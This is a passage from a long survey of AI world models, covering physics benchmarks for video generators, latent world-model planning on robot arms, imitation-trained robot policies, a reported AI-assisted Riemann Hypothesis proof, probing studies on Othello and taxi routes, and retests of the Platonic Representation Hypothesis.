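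The generators were much better at new combinations of familiar parts. When the researchers increased the number of scene types in training from 6 to 60, the share of physically wrong videos fell from 67% to 10%. This partly supports the scaling camp, because real video contains an enormous number of combinations, but those combinations don't help a robot that has to act in a way nobody has filmed.

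Physics-IQ, a benchmark that Saman Motamed and colleagues released in January 2025, compares generated video with real footage. A generator is given the start of a filmed event, such as a row of dominoes about to fall, and the motion it generates is compared with what the camera recorded. A score of 100 means the generated video is as close to the recording as a second recording of the same event would be. The best generator in the original study scored 29.5. OpenAI's Sora scored only about 10, although its videos were the hardest to distinguish from real ones.

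Those scores are now out of date. In June 2026 Internò and colleagues reported 50.0 for MAGI-1, a generator with 24 billion parameters. When they generated 16 videos for each scene and kept the least jerky, the score rose to 64.5. Choosing by V-JEPA 2's prediction error instead gave 62.3, so the error is useful for ranking videos even though it is a poor test of physics. Always choosing the best video would have given 72.9.

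Much of this progress depends on what the generator starts from. With the same selection method, MAGI-1 reached 64.5 when it started from three seconds of video, but only 38.6 from a single image. With video, it can continue a motion that is already visible. The selected videos also tended to contain less movement, which helps when a generator's typical error is adding motion that shouldn't be there.

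Other tests show less progress. LikePhys has 650 matched pairs of videos, and a generator passes a pair if it assigns a higher likelihood to the possible video than to the impossible one. Twelve generators averaged between 39% and 56%, according to Internò and colleagues. These averages include large, consistent errors, such as on videos of a flag, where eight of the twelve gave the impossible version the higher likelihood more than 75% of the time. The test requires access to a model's internals, so outsiders can't use it on closed systems such as Veo.

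### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

A model can predict accurately and still not have learned the law behind its data. Keyon Vafa and colleagues demonstrated this in July 2025 in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict the next positions of planets in simulated solar systems. Its predictions were accurate, even for solar systems not in its training data.

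They then fine-tuned the model on a few examples of the force acting on a planet, which should have been enough if it already represented planetary motion in terms of gravity. But the forces it predicted were badly wrong. A program that searched for the formula best describing them found a nonsensical law, and a different one for each sample of solar systems.

Johannes Kepler had a similar kind of knowledge. He could predict where planets would be from the shapes and timing of their orbits, decades before Newton explained those orbits with gravity. Kepler's rules can predict the path of an undisturbed planet, but not that of a spacecraft that fires its engine.

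The force on a planet is hard to learn from its positions. If the planet's mass doubled, the force would double, but its path around a much heavier star would hardly change. Training on positions therefore does little to make a model encode the mass. Training it to predict representations instead would have the same problem, because the limitation is in the data. Adding data on how planets respond to different pushes would probably help more than changing what the model predicts.

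### Scale or the objective

Model and dataset size have had a weak and inconsistent effect on physics scores. Garrido and colleagues found that larger V-JEPA encoders tended to do better on IntPhys, but one with 115 million parameters already scored over 85%. Cutting the training video from 15 years to 128 hours made little difference, as long as the amount of training stayed the same. V-JEPA 2, which had an encoder the same size as V-JEPA's but a much larger training dataset, did better than V-JEPA on IntPhys 2 and worse on IntPhys. Punzo and colleagues found no general advantage for larger versions of the same models. Among the generators tested on LikePhys, enlarging Wan2.1 from 1 billion to 14 billion parameters raised its score from 52.0% to 56.2%, while enlarging CogVideoX from 2 billion to 5 billion lowered its score from 51.8% to 50.2%.

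Whether a model predicts pixels or representations doesn't settle how well it captures the way the world works, either. V-JEPA had a large lead over VideoMAEv2 on the original IntPhys but almost none on IntPhys 2. With trained readouts, which approach does better depends on the test.

More specific changes have better evidence. Comparing alternative actions made Fork-JEPA's surprise more specific to impossible motion, and MotionJEPA's loss term stopped the encoder from leaving the ball out of its representation. *Time-JEPA*, which adds physical measurements over time to training, raised V-JEPA's score on GRASP from 50.7% to 57.8%, but fine-tuning on video alone had already brought it to 55.6%. These gains came mostly from small models in simple scenes, and no study has yet tested such a model at increasing sizes on IntPhys 2.

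For now, a model's physics scores depend more on which situations and changes it is trained to predict than on its size or on whether it predicts pixels or representations. Video generators have become substantially better at continuing real footage since 2025, and both more scale and better methods probably contributed. No single model tested without labelled examples has come anywhere near the 96% that people score on IntPhys 2, a test of judging whether an event is possible.

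## Whether the models can plan and guide robots

A world model that does badly on tests of intuitive physics can still help a robot move a cup. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, planners that used latent world models chose good actions reliably only a few steps ahead. With intermediate goals, they could plan far enough ahead to do simple jobs, such as putting a cup in a bowl. Using a larger predictor alone has not had this effect. Policies trained on many demonstrations have been more successful in real homes. When demonstrations are scarce, combining a policy with a world model works much better than using the policy alone.

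### V-JEPA 2-AC on real robot arms

Assran and colleagues tested V-JEPA 2-AC on robot arms in two labs that did not appear in its training data. They compared it with Octo, a policy that was pretrained on over a million robot recordings and also accepts a photograph of the goal. In the second lab they also tested Cosmos, Nvidia's video generator, after fine-tuning it to respond to the robot's actions. Each percentage for a single lab comes from ten trials.

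| Task | Octo, both labs | V-JEPA 2-AC, both labs | V-JEPA 2-AC, second lab | Cosmos, second lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% | 60% | 0% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% | 20% | 20% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% | 80% | 0% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% | 50% | 0% |

Cosmos was also much slower. On the same graphics processor, it took four minutes to choose each action, while V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds and evaluated ten times as many candidates. Cosmos therefore needed about 0.3 seconds per predicted outcome, compared with 0.002 for V-JEPA 2-AC. A pick-and-place attempt of 18 actions would take 72 minutes with Cosmos and about five with V-JEPA 2-AC.

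The difference in speed supports LeCun's argument that predicting representations saves computation. The success rates are weaker evidence that Cosmos predicts badly, because its planner considered far fewer candidates. Cosmos also has seven billion parameters, so a smaller generator would narrow the speed gap. Even 16 seconds per action is too slow for most household work.

Three photographs guided V-JEPA 2-AC through the pick-and-place tasks. The planner worked toward a photograph of the object in the gripper for four steps, then one of the object near its destination for ten, and then one of the finished scene for four. In *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), a version of V-JEPA 2-AC given only the final photograph failed in all 100 pick-and-place trials.

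Camera position also affected planning, because the model has to work out from the image which way the robot's movements point, and the robot's base is often out of view. Assran and colleagues tried several positions by hand before finding one that worked well. In one example, the planner's score was best for a movement about half as long as the correct one. Replanning after every action can correct an error like that.

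### How far ahead planning works

In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (September 2026), Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar measured how far ahead such models can guide a planner. They built each world model by training a small predictor on top of a frozen encoder, using data from Meta-World, a simulator in which a robot arm opens doors, presses buttons and moves objects. The five encoders were V-JEPA 2, V-JEPA 2.1, the pixel predictor VideoMAEv2, DINOv2, and VideoPrism, which learns partly from captions.

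Alrasheed and colleagues' main test starts partway through a successful demonstration. The model predicts the results of the expert's next five steps and of 100 random alternatives. A score then ranks these sequences by how close the predicted states come to a target taken from later in the demonstration. The researchers called the ranking reliable if, on average, no more than 10% of the random sequences ranked above the expert's.

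With five-step predictions, the ranking was reliable only for targets five to ten steps ahead, depending on the encoder, but the expert needed 16 to 53 steps to finish the tasks. On 2,958 recordings of real robots, the reliable range was zero to five frames, though a frame is not the same length as a simulator step. V-JEPA 2-AC itself favoured the recorded actions when the target was one frame ahead, but was close to chance at ten. It was trained on a different dataset, which may explain part of the failure.

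Alrasheed and colleagues then made the predictor 81 times larger, going from under 4 million parameters to about 305 million. Its predictions improved, but the range stayed at ten steps. Training V-JEPA 2.1's predictor on five successive predictions of its own, instead of one, had raised the range from five steps to ten. Training it on twenty made no further difference.

To test whether prediction errors caused the failures, the researchers replaced the world model with the simulator, which makes no such errors. The planner still looked five steps ahead. It succeeded in 92% of episodes when the target was five steps away and in 41% when it was twenty steps away. With the learned model, it succeeded in 40% of episodes at twenty steps, so a better predictor would have helped little at that distance.

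The problem is the score, which in the simulator experiment was the distance between the current and target positions of the robot's hand and the objects. Suppose the hand is at 0 centimetres on a table, a cup is at −20, and both should end up at +30. The distance from the goal is √(30² + 50²) ≈ 58. If the hand moves straight to +30 without the cup, the distance falls to 50. If it goes to the cup first, the distance rises to about 71 and stays above 50 until the hand has carried the cup back past −5. A planner that can't look that far ahead will leave the cup behind, even if it predicts every movement perfectly.

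Predicting further ahead solves this. When the target was twenty steps away, a third of the random sequences beat the expert's when the model made five-step predictions. That fell to about 16% with ten-step predictions and to zero with twenty-step predictions. Alrasheed and colleagues also let planners based on V-JEPA 2.1 control the simulated robot from start to finish on 16 tasks.

| What the planner had | Success |
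|---|---|
| Five-step predictions, no new observations after the first | 23% |
| Five-step predictions, a new observation after each step | 30% |
| Thirty-step predictions, new observations, same computation | 47% |
| Thirty-step predictions, new observations, six times the computation | 52% |
| Five-step predictions, new observations, expert subgoals five steps ahead | 76% |

The subgoals helped most, but they came from an expert's solution to the same episode. The 76% success rate therefore measures how well the planner works when it is given the intermediate steps. It still needed a trained world model to reach them. In a smaller test with the same kind of subgoals, an untrained predictor succeeded in only 0.8% of episodes. The goal images in the other rows also made the task easier, because they showed the same episode completed. When the image came from another episode, where the objects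 could be in different places, thirty-step predictions raised success only from 25% to 32%, even with six times the computation.

These results favour LeCun's view that long tasks need a hierarchy, and count against the simplest scaling forecast, that a bigger predictor will plan further ahead. However, the study compared predictor sizes only with five-step predictions, where even a perfect predictor fails. Accuracy may matter more in longer predictions. On eight tasks with targets twenty steps away, a planner that looked twenty steps ahead succeeded in 37% of episodes with the learned model and 55% with the simulator. A larger predictor might close some of that gap.

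The two planners in that comparison also used different scores. With five-step predictions on the same tasks, the learned model did better than the simulator, 17% against 4%. The distance between V-JEPA 2.1's representations may have been a better guide to progress than the distance between positions. That would favour abstract representations, though nobody has isolated the effect.

Whether a larger encoder would help remains an open question, because all five had roughly 300 million parameters. The choice of encoder did matter. In a harder test on three tasks, the model predicted all twenty steps to the target, and the alternatives were small variations on the expert's actions. On average, 13% of the alternatives beat the expert with V-JEPA 2.1, 21% with V-JEPA 2, 29% with VideoMAEv2, 34% with DINOv2 and 35% with VideoPrism. These results favour latent prediction of video, but the encoders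 had different training data, and DINOv2 had been the best of the five in the easier test.

### Changing the colours

A world model that has learned how pushing works should perform equally well whatever colour the table is. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues tested this in *stable-worldmodel* (May 2026) with Push-T, a simulated task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block to a target position. They compared LeWorldModel and PLDM, two JEPAs trained from scratch, with DINO-WM, which adds a predictor to a frozen DINOv2.

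| Change to the scene | LeWorldModel | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8% | 50.8% | 20.0% |
| Colour of the background | 6% | 6% | 10% |
| Colour of the agent | 12% | 8% | 18% |
| Size of the block | 20% | 18% | 16% |
| Shape of the block | 12% | 14% | 8% |
| Shape of the agent | 26% | 52% | 18% |

LeWorldModel scored 94% and DINO-WM 92% in the paper's standard Push-T test, so this version was probably harder even before any changes. Still, recolouring the background eliminated nearly nine-tenths of the two JEPAs' successes. Predicting representations evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will ignore irrelevant detail.

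A defender of JEPA could reply that the background never varied in training, so the encoder could not learn that it was irrelevant. This is reasonable, but the scaling camp would also recommend more varied data. DINO-WM, whose encoder had learned from a huge range of photographs, lost only two points when the agent or the block changed colour, although its score was much lower to begin with.

Maes and colleagues found that a model's prediction error was a poor indicator of whether its plan would work, because the errors for successful and failed plans largely overlapped. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *ATM*. If moving a gripper left or right changes the representation in almost the same way, a model can predict the next representation accurately and still give the planner no basis for choosing a direction.

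Researchers trained a small network to work out which action had caused a change between two real, encoded observations. Its performance on this task tracked planning success much better than the usual prediction loss did. Using real observations matters because a predictor receives the action as an input and can leave traces of it in its output that real changes don't contain. For pairs of models whose success rates differed by more than five points, the researchers' measures correctly identified the better planner 98.8% of the time. Anyone who wants to know whether scaling helps planning should therefore track a measure like this alongside the loss as models grow.

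### Planning on several timescales

If nearby subgoals are so useful, a world model that could generate its own would be a large step forward. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* adds a second predictor that estimates the result of a sequence of actions at once. The planner uses it to find a coarse route to the goal, then looks for individual actions that lead to the first intermediate state on that route. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) and *Beyond a Single Latent Space* (Zhao, Yue and colleagues, 2026) give each level of planning its own representation as well as its own predictor.

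| Work | Test | One level | Several levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* | Real arm, pick up and place a cup | 0% | 70% |
| | Real arm, pick up and place a box | 0% | 60% |
| | Real arm, open or close a drawer | 30% | 70% |
| | Push-T, goal 75 steps away | 17% | 61% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Simulated four-legged "ant" in a maze | 18% | 73% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Five simulated tasks, goals 100 steps away | 39% | 70% |

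The results on the real arm matter most, because the robot received only one photograph, showing the finished scene. The upper level summarises each chunk of actions in four numbers, while eight ordinary actions of seven numbers each would need 56. The planner therefore has a much smaller space to search. Most of the remaining failures were near misses or misjudged depth, which suggests that coarse subgoals lose detail a gripper needs. The 50 trials with each object covered only ten combinations of start and goal, so the percentages are less certain than they would be with 50 different combinations.

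On Push-T, the one-level planner still did worse than the two-level system when given a model with as many parameters, and the larger model sometimes lowered its performance. This is better evidence for hierarchy over size than the 81-fold comparison, though it comes from a single simulated task.

H-JEPA, published in October 2026, is a small version of the stacked JEPAs that LeCun proposed in 2022. As he predicted, the upper levels dropped fast-changing detail, such as the position of the ant's legs, and kept the ant's place in the maze. The model scored 39% with two levels, 73% with three and 63% with four. A hierarchy that used one representation throughout scored a little over half as much as the three-level version.

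Zhang and colleagues also kept the three-level model's bottom-level planner but measured distance to the goal in the top level's representation, and the planner succeeded 22% of the time. Measuring distance more abstractly therefore added little by itself, and most of the benefit required splitting the route into stages.

The upper levels dropped detail only where some things changed much faster than others. In the simulated manipulation tasks, where things changed at similar speeds, the upper levels dropped little detail. This is a problem for LeCun's plan, because manipulation is most of what a household robot does.

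H-JEPA failed completely when it was first trained on real robot recordings. The recordings came from many different rooms, and the encoder represented the room but left out the arm, because a room hardly changes within a clip and is easier to predict. Zhang and colleagues fixed this by adding a loss that requires the model to recover the action from two successive representations. This result partly answers Majumdar's question about whether the most predictable features are the ones a robot needs, since in this case they were not.

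With that term, planning with two levels took less computation than planning with one and produced paths closer to the recorded ones. Zhang and colleagues have not yet tried the model on a physical robot.

In late 2025, LeCun predicted "baby" versions of his architecture within 12 months. H-JEPA, which he and colleagues at AMI Labs co-wrote, appeared within that time. It has the hierarchy he described but no learned evaluations of good and bad outcomes, so it only partly fulfils his prediction.

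More distant goals are still hard to reach. On Push-T, the success rate of Zhao and colleagues' model fell from 86% with goals 50 steps away to 41% with goals 100 steps away. At 100 steps, its lead over the best rival on each of the five tasks averaged eight percentage points, much smaller than its lead over a one-level planner.

Other researchers are trying to make planning faster. In *LeFlow*, Huang, Shangguan and colleagues (2026) trained a generator to propose whole paths through LeWorldModel's representation space. A second network turns each path into actions, and LeWorldModel checks where the actions would lead. Compared with the usual search, this method raised success from 89% to 95% on Push-T and from 73% to 100% on a task with a cube, and it took about a tenth of the time. Because the generator learns from recorded trajectories, the system is partly a policy, so LeCun's sharp distinction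 between planners and policies may not hold in practice.

### Policies trained on many demonstrations

Most robotics companies have instead trained policies by imitation. The leading kind, called a vision-language-action model, turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* compares its hierarchical planner with one of these policies, π0.5-DROID. The policy succeeded in 68% of trials with the cup and 36% with the box, compared with 70% and 60% for the planner.

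The planner had trained on about 130 hours of robot recordings, roughly 1/77 as much data as the policies. Its goal was also easier to interpret, because a photograph, unlike an instruction, shows exactly where the cup should go. So world models seem to learn more from each hour of robot data, as LeCun expects, but the result doesn't show that policies are near their limit.

Fanqi Lin, Yingdong Hu and colleagues collected over 40,000 demonstrations and ran more than 15,000 trials on real robots for *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024). Performance in new environments improved roughly as a power law in the number of different environments and objects in the training data, while extra demonstrations in the same environment soon stopped helping. Using data that four people collected in one afternoon, they trained policies for two tasks, which succeeded about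 90% of the time in new environments with new objects.

Physical Intelligence applied the same idea to robots in homes in April 2025 with π0.5, a policy trained on about 400 hours of household work by mobile robots and a much larger mixture of other robot data and web data. It could clean kitchens and bedrooms in homes it hadn't trained in, though not reliably. As the number of training homes approached 100, it performed nearly as well in a new home as a policy that had also trained in that home.

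Generalist AI, another robotics company, announced in November 2025 that it had trained a policy called GEN-0 on 270,000 hours of manipulation data, over 4,000 times as much as V-JEPA 2-AC's 62 hours. The error in its predicted actions fell as a power law as the training data grew, but models of about a billion parameters stopped benefiting from more data. Lower error on recorded actions doesn't always mean more completed tasks, so this result is weaker evidence than trials in unfamiliar homes.

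These results favour the scaling camp on what works in a home. LeCun can fairly object that a system which needs data from 100 homes learns very differently from a child. He forecast that language models would lose their central place by 2030. Vision-language-action models are usually built on language models, so that forecast will look less likely if policies like π0.5 keep improving at this rate.

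A policy can also learn from predicting images without ever planning. In *DriveVLA-W0*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2025) note that a driving policy receives a huge amount of visual input, but training usually corrects only a few numbers, such as the car's next positions. They added a second task, generating images of the road. On a private dataset of 70 million frames, the policy gained more from additional data with this task than without it. The car doesn't generate images while driving, so the second task adds no delay.

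This supports the idea that a network learns something useful about the world by predicting images. It doesn't show whether predicting representations would have worked as well or better, because the main comparison is with policies trained on actions alone.

### Practising inside a video model

A policy trained only to imitate doesn't learn what happens when it makes a mistake. Yang argued at the Mila workshop that robots lack the later stage of training that made language models useful, in which a model tries things and learns from the results. Real robots are slow at this because each can attempt only one thing at a time, whereas a video model can run many attempts in parallel.

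*World-Gymnast* does this in four steps, according to the notes in *World Modeling Workshop 2026*.

1. The policy receives a starting image and proposes actions.
2. The video model generates what the camera would record if the robot carried them out.
3. A vision-language model watches the video and judges whether the robot completed the task.
4. Reinforcement learning makes the successful actions more likely.

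The policies from Yang's team outperformed simulator-trained policies on three of four tasks. That result is harder to dismiss because the tests took place at a robot station at Berkeley that the team did not control. Engineers had to build an exact digital copy of each scene for the simulator, whereas the video model could start from a photograph.

This is good evidence for Yang's prediction that video generators will be useful training environments. It also supports Majumdar's point that a model that produces images has practical value. But the comparison is with a hand-built simulator, not a latent world model. A policy that read representations directly might learn just as well inside a latent world model, and the speed gap between V-JEPA 2-AC and Cosmos suggests it might learn far faster.

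### Letting a world model check a policy

A planner spends most of its search on pointless movements, so Alrasheed and colleagues used a policy to narrow the options. At each step, a fine-tuned version of π0, the predecessor of π0.5, generated eight action sequences, and they used a world model based on V-JEPA 2.1 to select the one whose predicted result was closest to an expert subgoal.

The success rate across the 16 Meta-World tasks rose from 65% to 77% and didn't fall on any task. On the seven tasks where the policy had the most room to improve, the learned model produced 82% of the gain that the perfect simulator would have, so today's world models are already nearly good enough for this job.

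The policy's proposals limit what the world model can do. On variants of familiar tasks, such as closing a tap instead of opening it, using the world model to choose among the proposals raised success from 25% to 49%. A planner that ignored the policy and searched freely with the same kind of subgoals succeeded 99% of the time. On tasks with new objects or motions, the combination of policy and world model succeeded 6% of the time and the free search 10%. World models handled small changes to a task better than the policy did, as LeCun would expect, but neither could handle really new tasks.

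These tests still relied on subgoals from an expert. *PILOT* (Liu, Cui and Desingh, 2026) replaced the expert with a video generator. A small version of Wan, Alibaba's open video model, generates a video of the task from the current camera image and an instruction, and six evenly spaced frames become the subgoals. π0 proposes actions towards each subgoal. A latent world model with a frozen DINOv3 encoder then searches for better actions near the proposal, looking only two steps ahead.

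Researchers tested PILOT on a real robot arm, with 20 trials of each of four pick-and-place tasks. Wan and π0 learned from ten demonstrations per task, and the world model also trained on about five hours of undirected robot play.

| System | Successes in 80 trials | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| World model with a photograph of the final goal | 0 | 0% |
| π0 alone | 11 | 13.8% |
| World model with generated subgoals | 44 | 55.0% |
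| World model with generated subgoals and π0's proposals | 55 | 68.8% |

The generated subgoals accounted for most of the improvement. The further gain from π0 is plausible but less certain, since a difference of 11 successes in 80 trials could be partly luck. In simulated Push-T, even a policy that succeeded only 3.3% of the time on its own made the search more efficient.

Ten demonstrations per task is very little training data for a policy, so the 13.8% doesn't show how π0 would do with thousands. PILOT also moves on to the next subgoal after a fixed number of steps, whether or not the robot has reached the current one, so a robot that drops the cup will carry on as though it were still holding it.

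Majumdar predicted that video models and JEPAs would eventually work together in robots, and PILOT is an early example of something close to that. The video supplies the route and the latent model checks which actions are feasible, so the video doesn't have to be physically exact and the latent model doesn't have to predict far ahead. This counts against both LeCun's advice to stop working on generative models and the hope that a video generator will be enough by itself.

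## Whether language and multimodal models learn world models as they grow

Many of the best robot policies rely on a language model, yet LeCun expects language models to lose their central place in AI systems by January 2030. The strongest evidence against that forecast comes from mathematics, where systems built on language models have solved problems that people had failed to solve for generations. Language models also learn some of the structure behind their training data, such as the board of a game when they are trained only on lists of moves. It is less clear that larger models learn a coherent model of the physical world, or that they learn the same one from text as from images.

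### Proofs of famous problems

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had, "working with Claude, discovered a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis". Claude is Anthropic's language model. The 1859 hypothesis is about the distribution of prime numbers (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, which also quotes the announcement).

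The proof is 17 million lines long, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). Alpöge released it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, and by the next day independent mathematicians had confirmed it with several proof checkers. Also on 20 November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Their result is stronger than the one OpenAI released in September.

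Alpöge also tried to produce a version of the Riemann proof for human readers, but it ran to over 250,000 pages and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). Mathematicians usually want a proof to explain a result through a few well-chosen ideas. This proof may contain such ideas, but nobody has extracted them yet. It is therefore much stronger evidence that the system can solve hard problems than that it solves them through compact abstractions.

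In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Alex Kantrowitz, LeCun said that human-level AI would not come from "just scaling up LLMs", according to the transcript in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* He also said that language models would have an enormous memory but would not be able to invent solutions to new problems. The proof shows that the second claim was wrong, at least in mathematics. The first could still be right, because Claude had a proof checker and a professional mathematician to work with.

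An older argument of LeCun's also looks weaker. In talks from 2023 onwards, he argued that a language model's mistakes compound as a robot's do, so its chance of completing a long task correctly shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. With one mistake per million lines, the chance of writing 17 million correct lines in one attempt would be about 1 in 24 million. This calculation holds only if nothing catches the mistakes. The proof checker Lean rejects a faulty step, so the system can try another.

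### Whether mathematics is a special case

LeCun argued at the Mila panel in February 2026 that reasoning with symbols works unusually well in mathematics and code. This was nine months before the Riemann proof, so he didn't invent the exception to explain the proof away. But his earlier remark about inventing solutions made no exception for mathematics, and experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025.

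He is probably right that these fields are unusual, but this seems to be more because programs can check the work than because it is written in symbols. Historians also write in symbols, but no program can check an argument about why Rome fell.

Lean is a world model in the sense used here. The state is the list of statements that remain to be proved, the action is a proof step, and Lean computes the next state exactly. The language model acts as a policy that proposes steps, much as π0 proposed movements for a world model to check. This fits LeCun's view that reliable reasoning needs a way to predict consequences. But the proof doesn't show that Claude learned a world model, because people had already written one for it. Nobody has written an equivalent that a robot could use to predict whether a wet glass will slip.

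Code has a similar structure. According to the notes in *Panel Discussion*, LeCun described a program's state as the values of its variables plus its call stack (the record of which functions are running), and each instruction as an action. Meta's Code World Model, a language model from 2025, was trained partly on records of running programs and predicts such states as text. LeCun would prefer a model that works with abstract states and could, for example, store that a list of a million numbers is sorted without storing the numbers.

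He doubted that leading language models contain an implicit world model of code that a planner could use, because nothing in their architecture separates states from actions. Bengio thought they probably learn part of one, since their training text is full of statements about what happens if somebody does something. A network can learn a distinction that nobody built into it, so researchers can't settle this from the architecture and have to look inside the models.

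### Board games and taxi routes

In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model only on lists of moves from Othello, a board game with 64 squares. The model learned to predict legal next moves. The researchers then trained a readout to determine from the network's internal numbers whether each square was empty or held a black or white disc. The readout was wrong less than 2% of the time.

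A readout can find information that a model never uses, so they also changed the model's internal numbers to represent a board with one disc flipped. The model's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. This is good evidence that the model tracked the state of the board and used it to choose moves. In 2025 Yifei Yuan and Anders Søgaard trained seven language models on Othello, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and found that the models learned similar features of the board.

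A 2024 study of New York taxi routes was less encouraging. Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained language models on turn-by-turn directions, and the models almost always proposed legal turns. But when the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by one model's routes, it included streets that don't exist, some of them running over others at impossible angles. Closing 1% of the real streets cut the model's accuracy from nearly 100% to 67%, although a driver with a correct map would have gone around the closures.

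The two studies differ partly in their data. Li's most accurate model learned from random legal games, which covered many unusual positions. Taxi drivers take sensible routes, and predicting those rarely required information about the streets off them. Vafa and colleagues found that models trained on random routes learned more accurate maps. Similarly, Klindt and colleagues found that random movements of a simulated robot arm gave a much better representation than purposeful ones.

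These models were small and learned a single task. In 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark studied Llama 2, which was trained on ordinary text. They found that a linear readout could recover the latitude and longitude of places from the model's representations of their names, and that larger versions gave more accurate positions. This is evidence that some knowledge of geography improves with scale. But the coordinates of places don't determine which streets connect, and the taxi models got those connections wrong.

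### Spatial reasoning from video

Multimodal models, which combine a language model with an image encoder, can answer questions about space directly. In December 2024 Jihan Yang and colleagues tested them on videos filmed while walking through rooms, asking, for example, how far the fridge is from the sofa. The best model scored about 45%, compared with 79% for people. A model asked to mark objects on a grid was fairly accurate for objects close together and less so for those far apart, as if it had several local maps and no overall one. Step-by-step reasoning, which helps greatly in mathematics, didn't help here.

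Part of the problem was missing training data. In November 2025 a group that included LeCun and Fei-Fei Li trained a model called Cambrian-S on 590,000 spatial examples, and its score on the same test rose by about 30 percentage points. It still did badly on new tests with videos lasting up to several hours, so the group added a module that predicts the representation of the next frame and uses its prediction errors to decide what to remember. Adding the module improved the results.

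This turned out to be weaker evidence for adding latent prediction to a language model than it first seemed. Vishaal Udandarao and colleagues soon showed that simple image matching, with no model of space, could score 95% on one of the new tests. For the other, which asks how many different objects appear in a video, they repeated each video several times. The correct answer stayed the same, but Cambrian-S's score fell from 42% to zero, apparently because it had learned that a change of scene means a new room. Newer models may do better on all these tests, but their scores will mean little unless researchers also check for shortcuts like this one.

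### Do larger models converge?

If text and images both record the same world, models trained on either might learn the same representation of it. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that this is already happening as models grow. The name refers to Plato's prisoners, who see only shadows on a cave wall. If the hypothesis is right, the choice between predicting words, pixels and representations affects how quickly a model learns about the world but not what it eventually learns, which would undermine much of LeCun's case.

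Their main measure uses 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. For each image, they find the ten other images with the closest representations in a vision model, and the ten other captions closest to its caption in a language model. If two of those captions belong to two of those images, the image and its caption score 0.2. The final score is the average over all image-caption pairs. Random choices would give about 0.01.

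Huh and colleagues found that language models that predicted text better also agreed more with vision models. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on a wide range of tasks were more similar to one another than those that did badly. The highest agreement score between language and vision models was 0.16, meaning fewer than two neighbours in ten matched. Huh and colleagues say they don't know whether this is strong or weak agreement.

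Huh and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect convergence. Certain contrastive methods learn representations whose dot product measures, up to a constant, how much more often two things occur together than they would by chance. (Baade and colleagues train their encoder to estimate the same quantity.) If every scene had exactly one image and exactly one description, image and text models would therefore learn the same value for a kettle and steam. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that their proof doesn't cover cases where images and descriptions contain different information. For example, people rarely mention the wall behind a kettle, and no photograph conveys a belief in free speech.

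### Retests of the convergence result

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Gröger, Wen and Brbić found that some measures of similarity rise with model size even when two representations are unrelated. One cause is that wider networks, which have more numbers per representation, get higher scores by chance. Another is that researchers usually report the best match between any two layers, and deeper models have more pairs to choose from. Two models with 12 layers each have 144 pairs, while two with 40 layers each have 1,600.

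To correct for both, they shuffled the captions and repeated the whole comparison many times, including the choice of layers. The corrected score is

(s − τ) / (1 − τ),

where s is the original score and τ is a threshold that only about 5% of shuffled scores exceed. If s is 0.30 and τ is 0.20, the corrected score is 0.125. For a measure that compares representations as a whole, the correlation with language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For the nearest-neighbour measure it stayed near 0.85, so Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which items are neighbours, but not on the distances between them.

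In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), You, Jang and colleagues extended this beyond close neighbours. For each model, they found the shortest set of links that joins all the items into one network, then counted how many links two models shared. The overlap generally increased with model size, but the increase largely disappeared when they also required the lengths of the shared links to match. This matters for robots because the planners in V-JEPA 2-AC and similar systems choose actions by their distance from the goal, so two models that link the same items could still lead a planner to choose different actions.

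A more serious problem is that the original test used few images. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated it with up to 15 million images. As the number of images grew, the agreement between a language model and DINOv2, measured on ten nearest neighbours, fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models or pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62.

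In a set of 1,024 images, the ten nearest neighbours of a car may just be the other vehicles. With millions of images, a vision model can find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make. Agreement stayed stable when Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1% as neighbours, or 150,000 of 15 million items. Language and vision models therefore agree on broad categories but organise the details differently. An agreement score of 0.008 is still about 12,000 times what chance would give, but most of the remaining matches in the larger collections were near-duplicate images.

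Longer captions increased agreement between language and vision models only up to about 100 to 250 words. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that recent ones with better scores on reasoning and general knowledge no longer agreed more with DINOv2. When they ranked models by how well they predict text, the trend toward greater agreement partly continued. They didn't test what happens when the language and vision models both grow, so the hypothesis could still hold.

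*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects on philosophical grounds that correlation can't determine what a representation stands for. For example, a network might respond the same way to dogs and to foxes at dusk. It could represent "dog" and be wrong about the foxes, or represent "dog, or fox at dusk" and be right both times. The essay recommends studying how a system uses its representations in a task, as the Othello researchers did when they flipped a disc.

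Even full convergence would be far from showing that the models had learned world models, because the measure compares still images with captions. Two models could represent a glass as equally similar to a cup without either being able to predict what happens when somebody drops the glass.

### Training on language and vision together

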